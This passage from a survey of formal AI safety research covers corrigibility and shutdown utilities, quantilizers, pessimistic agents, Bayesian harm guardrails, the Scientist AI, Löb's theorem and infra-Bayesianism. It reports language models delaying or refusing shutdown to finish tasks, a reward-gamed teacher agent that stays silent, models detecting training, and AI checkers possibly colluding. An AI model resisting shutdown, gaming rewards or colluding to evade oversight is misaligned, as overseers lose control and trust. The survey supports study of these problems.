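Changing the weights doesn't help much. A larger weight on low impact widens the smallest margin, but the other safety weights must then rise too, which raises M. No set of weights meets the conditions once γ reaches 0.1. For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards. But if M is the cap, two rewards can differ by at most 2M, and once γ is 0.5 or more, later steps could outweigh even a difference that large.

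Errors also loosen the bound on the probability of failure more over several steps. If γ = 0.005 and both errors are 0.01, the bound is 32% for one step and over 100% for two. With γ this small, the agent gives later steps very little weight, so a policy can be almost optimal and still disobey at the second step.

The theorem has two further parts, and neither gives much assurance. One tracks people's gradual loss of control on a meter from 0 to 1. Even if no failure occurs, the bound on the probability that the meter gets close to 1 is 61% after one step and 95% after ten. The other part guarantees people a net benefit only if the expected task utility is always B, the highest possible, and even then it allows no error. The agent's successors obey because the model assumes that every new agent inherits the same five utilities.

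Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) found a related problem in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. Enough remaining work can outweigh any finite reward for obedience. If obeying a shutdown instruction is worth 10 to the office robot and each remaining job is worth 1, the robot obeys with nine jobs left but refuses with eleven. An infinite reward wouldn't work either, because it would make every obedient option infinitely good and give the robot no reason to prefer useful work to useless work.

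Their solution is a lexicographic ranking, in which the agent compares its options by obedience first and uses the task only to break ties. Nayebi also calls the five-utility design lexicographic, but it uses finite weights. Under a true lexicographic ranking, obedience takes priority no matter how many jobs are left.

A strict ranking can also make an agent absurdly careful. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a strict rule against killing might refuse to drive, because any journey could end in a fatal accident. They consider shutdown easier because the instruction is clear, as long as the surrounding systems can cope with a sudden stop, as when a human pilot can take over from an aeroplane's autopilot. But if the robot can only make its obedience more or less likely, it would give up a whole day's mopping to check its switch again, even if this made it only a billionth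 more likely to obey. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to build an agent with such a ranking.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, avoids a ranking by changing the agent's goal. The agent predicts how much reward it would earn if it could block corrections without losing any reward, and pursues that predicted reward short-sightedly. Because the prediction already assumes that no correction happens, the agent gains nothing by blocking one. Hudson reports that this works for nearly any goal without loss of performance, and that it produced corrigible behaviour in gridworlds and, through prompts, in language models.

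### What the ranking leaves to people and training

Nayebi rewards waiting directly instead of deriving it from uncertainty, so the proof shows only that the reward for waiting is large enough. The design is still useful because the agent asks for approval even where private information would lead the AI in Garber and colleagues' game to bypass the user. However, always asking earned less than the best policy in their file-deleting example, and somebody has to answer every request.

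Today's language models don't reliably rank obedience first. When Biyani and colleagues tested shutdown requests during software repairs, the model's stated reason in 14.4% of the non-compliant responses was that the work was nearly finished. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to comply 1.6% of the time near the start of a session and 6.1% near the end. In one case, Kimi K3 verified that a shutdown request was genuine but postponed it anyway, because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". A strict ranking would prevent such delays, but only if training can produce one.

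Nayebi's truthfulness utility doesn't ensure that people learn what they need to know. A robot that says nothing gets the full score because it has made no false statement. When several true messages have equally low impact, Nayebi's agent picks the one that leads to the best result for its task, given how the person is likely to respond. If the task is badly specified, the agent might report that the floor will be clean by noon without mentioning that it will throw away somebody's papers. In the 2026 version, Nayebi replies that the impact penalty blocks truths that mislead people into irreversible outcomes. This protection depends heavily on the choice of auxiliary goals, and the proof assumes that a true message with no impact is always available.

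The person has to be vigilant too. In Nayebi's example, the agent is perfectly obedient and honest, but the person approves every request and so gets an action worth −2 when shutdown is worth −1. If the person is vigilant and shutdown is worth at least 0, a perfect agent does no harm on average. With the errors in the worked example, the guarantee weakens to an average of at least −0.16.

The guarantee depends most on training. According to Nayebi's abstract, it holds if the agent learns each utility to within a given mean-squared error, which is an average. But the theorems assume a limit on the error in every possible history. Suppose the learned sum is correct except in one history in a million, where it scores disobedience as deference, an error of 20. The mean-squared error is only 0.0004. An agent that searches for high-scoring plans may still find that history, where it would act without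 approval.

Limiting the error everywhere can take far more data than limiting the average. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) studied how many samples a learner needs to reconstruct an unknown neural network from its outputs. The number needed to guarantee a small error on every input grows exponentially with the number of input variables and the depth of the network. In one example, with 15 input variables, seven layers and a permitted error of about 0.001, it exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. The number needed for a small average error grows only polynomially. They also trained a network to fit a wavy curve. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest was 0.19. A model error of 0.19 in the five-utility example would push the bound on failure above 100%.

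Nayebi's condition may still be achievable, because the theorem covers continuous inputs rather than text, and prior knowledge about the utilities could make them easier to learn. But testing can't confirm that a system meets the condition, because tests cover only a sample of histories. Nayebi now describes the framework as a guide to what developers should estimate, not a "turn-key solution for current LLMs" (large language models).

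### An agent whose goal is shutdown

Nayebi's agent loses points for switching itself off, in line with the 2015 requirements. Thorstad drops the requirement that an agent never cause a shutdown request, because encouraging shutdown may be desirable if the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Vincent Conitzer goes much further and makes shutdown the agent's main goal.

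The agent is useful only because it can't easily achieve its main goal of shutting itself down. It runs inside two nested sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, with the shutdown button between them. An AI too weak to leave the inner sandbox pursues a secondary goal, such as answering questions. One strong enough to worry people breaks out and switches itself off. Developers have to provide a way out of the inner sandbox for every dangerous ability. For example, visiting a certain website once could open the sandbox, so that an AI that gained unrestricted internet access could shut itself down at once. An AI capable of manipulating people could get out by solving puzzles about what others are thinking.

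Conitzer's informal theorem, that people will never create a dangerous AI, represents each AI by a list of capability scores. It assumes that for every dangerous list, some lower list is already enough to break out of the inner sandbox. It also assumes that people will try an AI between those two levels before any stronger one, that this AI will press the button at once, and that people will then stop.

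The proof is that a weaker AI would have pressed the button before anyone could create a dangerous one, and people would have stopped.

Suppose an AI needs a hacking score of 5 to leave the inner sandbox and becomes dangerous at 8. Developers who go from a model scoring 4 to one scoring 6 get their warning. If the next model jumps from 4 to 9, the first AI that can reach the button can also break out of the outer sandbox. The theorem therefore requires capability gains between models to be small compared with the gap between the two levels.

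Conitzer explains how the other assumptions could fail. Developers might not think of every dangerous ability. An AI trained to complete all its objectives might delay shutdown until it had finished its secondary one, and change the world a great deal in the meantime. If the AI did press the button, its developers might strengthen the inner sandbox and switch it back on. The AI might also work well for so long that people came to depend on it, and only then find a way to the button.

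Nayebi's guarantee that people benefit holds only if someone notices when the agent is about to do harm. Conitzer's AI raises the alarm itself, but people still have to act on it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on regulating AI agents, objects that no engineer can ensure that developers will stop, as these proposals assume. It argues that because nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent, regulators should rely on external controls, including permissions that limit what the agent can do before anyone needs to stop it.

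## Limits on how hard an agent optimises

Conitzer's and Nayebi's designs work only if training gives the agent a particular goal. Other formalisms limit how hard the agent pursues its goal, in case that goal is wrong. The agent either stays close to behaviour that people already trust or assumes the worst about anything unfamiliar, so nobody has to write down what people really want.

### Quantilizers

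Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the simplest of these formalisms, the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead starts with a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible action, such as those a human trader might take. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of the remaining actions at random in proportion to its base probability.

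Suppose the office has recordings of a human cleaner's last 1,000 mornings, and the robot copies one of them each day. On one of those mornings, the cleaner got the best floor by using a solvent that made people ill. A robot that always copies the highest-scoring morning uses the solvent every day. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the ten best mornings, so it uses the solvent one day in ten.

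Let P(a) be the base probability of an action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Keeping only the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This holds for every such cost, including ones the designers never thought of. Quantilizing also prevents the way a KL penalty fails under heavy-tailed errors. That failure involved making a one-in-a-million answer 10,000 times as likely, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes no answer more than 100 times as likely.

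If the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe per decision, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. These limits add up, so after 10,000 decisions they total 100% and no longer limit the overall risk. Even if the limit held for each decision regardless of the earlier ones, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as high as 63%, compared with about 1% for the base distribution.

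The added risk can also multiply across decisions. Suppose a catastrophe requires three unusual actions in a row, and a person takes each 1% of the time, so the person causes it once in a million attempts. If each of the three actions also has the highest score, a quantilizer that decides one step at a time takes all three every time. To limit the increase in risk to a factor of 100, it would have to pick the whole sequence in a single draw, which requires ranking complete plans in advance.

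*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems with agents that are part of the world they act in, compares the base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely to be safe, although nobody has checked any individual apple. The paper also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. The designer still has to choose a threshold for how selective the agent should be. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which applies quantilization to agents whose reward signal may be wrong, left open the question of when an agent could set this threshold itself.

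### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, wanted a guarantee that covers an agent's whole lifetime. Like AIXI, their agent is a Bayesian learner with a set of possible world models. At every step, it selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities add up to more than β, a number just below 1. It then values each plan by its expected reward under whichever selected model is worst for that plan, and follows the highest-valued plan.

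Suppose the robot finds an unfamiliar cleaning fluid. Under its three models, which have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, using the fluid is worth 0.8, 0.6 and 0. Soap is worth 0.5 under all three. If β = 0.95, the robot keeps only the first two models and uses the fluid, which is worth at least 0.6. If β = 0.99, it keeps all three and uses soap.

A robot like this would never learn much, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor who can choose actions for it. The robot asks the mentor to choose when, under a random draw from the robot's beliefs, the mentor would do much better than the robot's own cautious plan, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero. They proved that the robot eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to zero.

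Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w).

Here w is the prior probability of the true world model. Its twin is a model that is identical until E happens and then gives zero reward forever, and c is the twin's prior probability divided by w. The two models make the same predictions until E happens, so no evidence before then can count against the twin. If β is high enough, the twin always stays among the models that the agent considers. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

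If w and c are both one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act for a long time first can raise the probability of the true model close to 1, which lowers the required β to 0.99999. Watching the mentor doesn't change c, though, because the twin fits the evidence equally well.

The designers don't have to know about E, but the agent's set of models must contain both the true world model and the twin. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model within some limit on computing time and memory, so the theorem covers only events that a program can detect within a similar limit. They assume almost nothing about the mentor, who could be incompetent or malicious, so the theorem doesn't rule out the mentor causing the catastrophe. People would have to trust the mentor even in strange situations that the agent has brought about.

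The theorem also applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing a new kind of catastrophe will probably also avoid being the first to cure a disease, if the cure is as easy to describe as the catastrophe. It can still outperform its mentor at familiar tasks. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time.

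### Why staying close to an imitator can fail

The KL penalty in RLHF already keeps a language model close to its base model, which is an imitator of human writing. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when the imitator is an ideal Bayesian learner with the same prior as AIXI.

An agent can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the person it imitates. Suppose a person never presses a certain button, but the imitator presses it 1% of the time because of its uncertainty about the person's behaviour. An agent that also presses it 1% of the time has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the person.

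The main theorem uses the same kind of twin as Cohen and Hutter's proof, but here the twin does harm. Every hypothesis about how people behave has a twin in which they behave that way until some unprecedented event and then maximise the agent's reward. If the event is simple, the twin's program is only slightly longer, and no past behaviour counts against it. Suppose the extra code is 30 bits long. The imitator must then give these twins about a billionth of its total probability, so an agent that waits for the event and then maximises its reward diverges from the imitator by only about 30 bits over its whole lifetime, or 0.00003 bits per action over a million actions.

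More training data hardly helps. Fewer simple events remain unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. A fixed budget limited its total KL divergence from the base model. With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing too. Empty replies counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 10, the agent did this some of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the base model's teacher in 89% of comparisons with the budget-20 agent and 85% with the budget-10 agent.

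With a budget of 10, the agent can always do something that the base model does in only one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. Most of the agent's divergence came from its first few replies, after which staying silent added little. In longer conversations, the budget-20 agent was silent even more often, although its divergence per token was lower. The experiment shows that an agent can switch to simple behaviour within a small budget. It doesn't test the more worrying claim that strategies for getting nearly the maximum reward are also simple enough to fit within a small budget.

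Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If one model says that the cleaner mops 70% of the time and sweeps 30%, and another says 90% and 10%, the imitator mops 70% of the time, sweeps 10% and asks for help the other 20%. A twin model can no longer make an inhuman action look possible, because the ordinary model gives that action a probability of zero. With high probability, any agent within a given KL divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the person. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) introduced the imitator and showed that events that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge. Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large language model.

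### A Bayesian limit on the probability of harm

Developers could leave the agent unchanged and check each action it proposes. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, proposed a guardrail that blocks an action if the probability of harm might be too high. The true probability is unknown because nobody knows which theory of the world is right, so the guardrail uses the highest probability that any plausible theory gives.

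The system ranks theories from most to least probable. It counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and every theory ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the highest estimate of harm among the plausible theories never falls below the true probability of harm, however long the system runs. As before, w is the prior probability of the true theory.

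Suppose the robot's three models of the cleaning fluid give these probabilities that it will make somebody ill.

| Model | Probability of the model | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 30% |
| C | 2% | 90% |

The weighted average is 4.3%, so a guardrail that uses the average and allows up to 5% would let the robot use the fluid. With α = 0.05, models A and B are plausible and the estimate is 30%. Lowering α to 0.01 makes model C plausible too and raises the estimate to 90%. If the true model had a prior probability of 20%, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 75% for α = 0.05 and at least 95% for α = 0.01.

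Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a game with ten slot machines, in which a reward above a certain level makes the machine explode and ends the game. There were 1,024 equally likely theories of the rewards, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the agent died often. The guardrail was useful only at settings in between, where the theorem guarantees little or nothing. At those settings it did about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average, which has no such guarantee.

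While a system for recording harm works properly, no evidence can distinguish the theory "this causes harm" from the theory "this causes the system to record harm". With a small enough α, both theories probably remain plausible. The guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper with the records, provided the first theory counts such tampering as harm.

### The Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Its main project is the Scientist AI, a system meant to predict what will happen without preferring any outcome. A guardrail could use such a predictor to estimate the probability of harm, but only if the predictor has no hidden goals.

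*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal case for training AI to make predictions without any stake in the results. Before training, a program rewrites the data to separate facts from claims, so that "the earth is flat" becomes "this author wrote that the earth is flat". The predictor then has to explain why people write what they do, and judge whether it is true, instead of learning to write like them. Training also has to be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never rewards a predictor for what its answers cause. A predictor may forecast that a warning will start a bank run, but it gets no extra reward for causing or preventing the run.

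They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the risk of some specified harm above a set threshold. The main theorem states that, at any point in training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

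The proof takes a few lines of algebra, and the guarantee depends on C and R being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10 to the power −20,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but this estimate does, and real errors may well be correlated. A predictor that can't recognise slow manipulation could make all 10,000 errors because of that single flaw.

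They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training doesn't systematically favour dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by accident, and nobody can compute C or R directly. Searching trained predictors for dangerous ones might prove that R is large but can't prove that it is small.

The theorem also measures harm by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data rather than by what would actually happen, so a predictor that overlooks a hazard doesn't count as dangerous if the data contain no sign of it. This guarantee is weaker than the 2024 result, which limited the true probability of harm. The new guardrail uses the predictor's overall estimate, with a cautious threshold, rather than the worst plausible theory. In the cleaning-fluid example, it would use an estimate of 4.3% instead of 90%.

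Small risks can accumulate here as they do for a quantilizer. Suppose the guardrail lets each answer raise the log-odds of harm by up to 0.01, or the odds by about 1%. If these increases added up, 1,000 answers could multiply the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that the total stays within the threshold, an assumption developers would have to check for each deployment.

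The programme's results so far are mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper lists what the program that rewrites the data must do but gives no algorithm for it, and it leaves tests of the main assumptions to future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, which LawZero is now studying.

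LawZero reports that in one of the programme's experiments, existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify the sentence at which researchers had disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. Some could also learn to distinguish random noise from dropout, a disturbance that developers have used in training. A model might therefore be able to detect that it is being trained, which would make good behaviour in training weaker evidence about its behaviour afterwards. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one layer of a larger system, in which independent controls also check the predictor's assessments.

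### Computation, missing hypotheses and lost ability

Quantilizers are fairly easy to compute for a single decision, but the Bayesian guarantees require calculations that are intractable for realistic sets of theories. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2024 that neural networks could learn to approximate these calculations. The proofs don't cover errors in the approximation, and an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

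These guarantees also require the truth to be among the system's hypotheses. If it isn't, and the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the system's beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth. A hypothesis can be close because it predicts ordinary days well, and still be badly wrong about a rare disaster. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents with only partial knowledge of their environment, is an attempt to remove this requirement.

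The loss of ability may be the hardest problem to avoid, because it comes from the same restriction that makes these agents safer. Cohen and colleagues expect their pessimistic imitator to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but not the best possible. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers are more doubtful about limiting optimisation. They expect it to reduce performance too much, because it weakens all of an agent's planning and not only the harmful part.

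A quantilizer needs a q of about p or less to reliably achieve something that the base distribution achieves with probability p. If the base distribution causes a catastrophe with probability r, the theorem's upper bound on the quantilizer's probability of causing it is then at least r/p. If human researchers would find a certain cure once in a billion attempts and cause a catastrophe once in a million, r/p is 1,000, so the theorem rules out nothing. The bound is useful only for tasks at which the trusted humans are much more likely to succeed than to cause a catastrophe.

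## Agents that reason about themselves and their successors

The Bayesian guarantees for cautious agents require a true model of the world to be among the agent's hypotheses. An office robot can't hold a fully detailed model of a world that includes the office, because the robot is smaller than the office and part of it. From 2013, MIRI's main research programme, Agent Foundations, studied idealised reasoning for agents in this position. One of its aims was to find out when an agent that rewrites itself, or builds a more capable agent, can expect its goals and safeguards to survive.

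### The agent inside its world

In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, both then at MIRI, use two characters to explain the problem. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller and can hold the whole game in his head. He never has to think about his own brain, because nothing in the game can change it. AIXI is an agent like Alexei. The other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to influence. That world is bigger than she is and may contain copies of her, and she is made of parts she could alter.

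An agent like Emmy can get even a simple choice wrong. Suppose a program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, is designed to get as much money as possible, and can read its own code. It searches for proofs about what it would get by taking each bill. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 bill leads to more money, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Consider the statement P: "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing."

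If P had a proof, the program would find it and take the $5. Both halves of P would then be true, the second because logic counts an if-statement as true when its condition is false. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the program can prove this.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, covers exactly this situation. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. In symbols, with □ for "is provable",

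□(□P → P) → □P.

So P is provable, and a program that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5. Searching for longer doesn't correct the mistake. Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty either, because if the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, calculating the expected value of taking it involves dividing zero by zero.

Agents that try to predict each other by running each other's programs never finish. One solution is a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. It answers at random wherever a definite answer would contradict itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how versions of AIXI with such an oracle can include one another among their hypotheses. A related agent, Self-AIXI, is also uncertain about its own policy. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures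 in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the oracle approach excellent, partly because a program can approximate a reflective oracle ever more closely. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what the theory implies about an agent that improves itself.

### Löb's theorem and the successor problem

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked when an agent that acts only on proofs can trust its successor. Suppose the office robot takes an action only if it can prove in a formal system T that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster robot that follows the same rule. It can't check the new robot's actions one by one, because it doesn't know what a more capable robot will think of. It needs a general argument:

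1. The new robot will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. Therefore, everything the new robot does will be safe.

The first robot can confirm step 1 by reading the new robot's program. By Löb's theorem, T can prove step 2 about a particular action only if T also proves that the action is safe. If T could prove step 2 for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, even harmful ones. A robot with reliable proofs therefore can't approve a successor that reasons as well as it does. This is the Löbian obstacle, and it also applies to the robot's trust in its own future decisions.

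One repair is to give the first robot a stronger system. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. A robot that reasons in T₁₀₀ can trust one that reasons in T₉₉. But each generation has a weaker system than the one before, and after a hundred generations the robot reasons in plain T and can't approve a successor that also reasons in T. This is a serious drawback, because designers want successors to become more capable.

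Agents could instead trust their successors without justification, but this leads to the procrastination paradox. Suppose the robot has to wax the floor once, on any day it likes. Each morning it trusts that tomorrow's robot will get the floor waxed, so it puts the job off. Tomorrow's robot reasons the same way, and the floor never gets waxed. According to *Embedded Agency*, the results that avoid both problems cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any outcome above a threshold.

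Probabilistic reasoning offers another way around Löb's theorem. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and the same year Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that can reason about its own probabilities. However, the system isn't feasible to compute.

Löb's theorem can help when the agents are equals. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate. If there were a proof that two FairBots cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. Critch (2016) extended the theorem to programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length, as any real program must. *Math for AI safety* reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since used a computer to check proofs of this kind of cooperation. *Formalization,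 Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) also replaces one of Critch's assumptions, about how easily a system can verify its own proofs, with a weaker statement that can be proved.

These results require programs that can read each other's code and reason about it formally. They hold whether or not the programs' goals are good, so AI systems assigned to check one another could, in principle, use the same reasoning to collude.

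### Logical induction

An agent that acts only on proofs can't use a well-supported guess. Mathematicians often make such guesses, but standard probability theory doesn't explain how, because an ideal Bayesian already knows every consequence of its beliefs. *Embedded Agency* explains that if an agent starts with rough probabilities for mathematical claims and updates them after each new proof, its beliefs swing wildly instead of settling down. This happens because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable set of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a rich enough theory.

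MIRI's best-known answer is logical induction. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), the short version of the theory, describes the agent's beliefs as prices in a stock market. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents means the agent gives the claim a probability of 50%, and anyone may buy or sell at that price. A separate process gradually proves more claims.

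The agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trader who risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits in this market. A trader is efficient if its strategy runs in polynomial time, so the computation it needs doesn't grow exponentially from day to day.

Suppose a new share appears every day that pays a dollar if some distant digit of π is a 7, and a long calculation later settles each claim. If the price stayed at 30 cents, a trader could keep selling. About one share in ten would pay out, so the trader would earn 20 cents a share on average, and the total profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices can't allow this, so the price settles near 10 cents unless some efficient method predicts the digits better.

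Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can meet this criterion, and that the criterion implies several other good properties. A logical inductor learns to predict which claims the slow process will prove, often long before it proves them. It never becomes permanently certain that a claim is false if the claim is consistent with the axioms. It also trusts its own later reasoning in a way that a robot relying only on proofs can't. Roughly speaking, if it learned that its future price for a claim would be at least 80 cents, it would value the claim at 80 cents or more now.

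All these properties hold only in the limit. The criterion permits a trader to make a billion dollars and then stop, because the total profit is still bounded. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves that changing a logical inductor's prices on a finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. A system could therefore price "this plan is safe" at 99 cents for its first million days, whatever the evidence, and still satisfy the definition. Developers who want to rely on the system on a particular day need to know how large its errors can be by then, but the criterion doesn't bound them. The known algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

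### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, which MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) describes as a framework for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true environment. According to *Embedded Agency*, a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all false still predicts nearly as well as the best of them, but its beliefs may oscillate forever and its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily wrong. All known results about how well AIXI acts, rather than predicts, assume that one of its hypotheses is true.

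In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. If M is the set, the value of an action a is its expected reward under the least favourable member:

value(a) = min over μ in M of E_μ[reward | a].

Suppose the office robot has to take a parcel upstairs. Taking the lift earns a reward of 10 if the lift works and 0 if it breaks down, while taking the stairs always earns 5. Breakdowns depend on the weather, the wiring and who is moving furniture. The robot can't model any of these, but it may know that the lift works at least 60% of the time whatever the conditions. Its hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions consistent with this. In the worst case, the lift's expected reward is 6, so the robot takes the lift.

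Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also plans for the worst case, but its guarantee requires one of its models to describe the world exactly. Here the true distribution only has to be in the set, and the set can leave most of the world unspecified.

The robot may not know which set is right. The lift might be guaranteed to work at least 60% of the time, or only 30%, in which case the stairs are better. Kosoy's theory measures learning by regret, the total reward the robot loses compared with what it could have guaranteed had it known the right set from the start. Regret bounds in learning theory often grow with the square root of the number of rounds. If the bound here were 10√N after N days, the robot could lose at most 100 in its first 100 days, an average of 1 a day, and at most an average of 0.1 a day over 10,000 days. Unlike logical induction, such a bound gives developers a limit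 on the total loss by a particular day.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), by Kosoy, covers the simplest setting, in which an agent repeatedly picks from the same options. It gives an algorithm with a proven upper bound on its regret, and proves lower bounds that no algorithm can beat. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), by Appel and Kosoy, extends the theory to problems with many states. Some of its hypotheses specify one action for each state and a minimum average result for that action, without predicting the results of other actions.

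These bounds are progress on learning, but they leave the main problems of alignment open. The robot learns about the lift partly by trying it, and a low average loss doesn't help if the first trip destroys the building. In the simplest setting this can't happen, because every round offers the same options again. The theory also takes the reward as given, so an infra-Bayesian agent with a badly chosen proxy would learn to guarantee a good score on that proxy.

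Recent work has moved towards practice. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) examines when agents of this type can compute their decisions efficiently. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that they perform better in the worst case than ordinary reinforcement learning agents.

### MIRI's judgement of its own programme

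In MIRI's 2020 update, Nate Soares, then executive director, said that a research programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed". The mostly unpublished programme, which was separate from Agent Foundations, sought a practical basis for AI that people could align without relying on the usual methods of training neural networks. Soares didn't know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. In the same update, MIRI named infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames as its two most interesting pieces of public work that year. Cartesian frames are a theory of agency that doesn't assume a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment.

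In January 2024, MIRI widened its verdict to the whole field of AI alignment, which it now thought very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It judged that progress so far, "including at MIRI", had been small relative to what was needed. It made policy and communications its priorities, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. One contributor dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength and that its experience in Agent Foundations could support regulation.

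MIRI wrote in a newsletter that the Agent Foundations team had left at the end of June 2024 to work independently. Demski wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee, giving only a personal opinion, still called the team "a slam dunk at the time".

MIRI had reason to judge its own work kindly, so its pessimism deserves weight. But it was mainly a judgement about how much time was left. In an autumn 2023 poll of its researchers, which most of them answered, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence was nine years away. MIRI didn't report finding a mistake in the theorems or a proof that the remaining problems were unsolvable. It also continued to fund some theory, including Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper, which the British government's research agency ARIA also supported.

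### Successor trust since 2025

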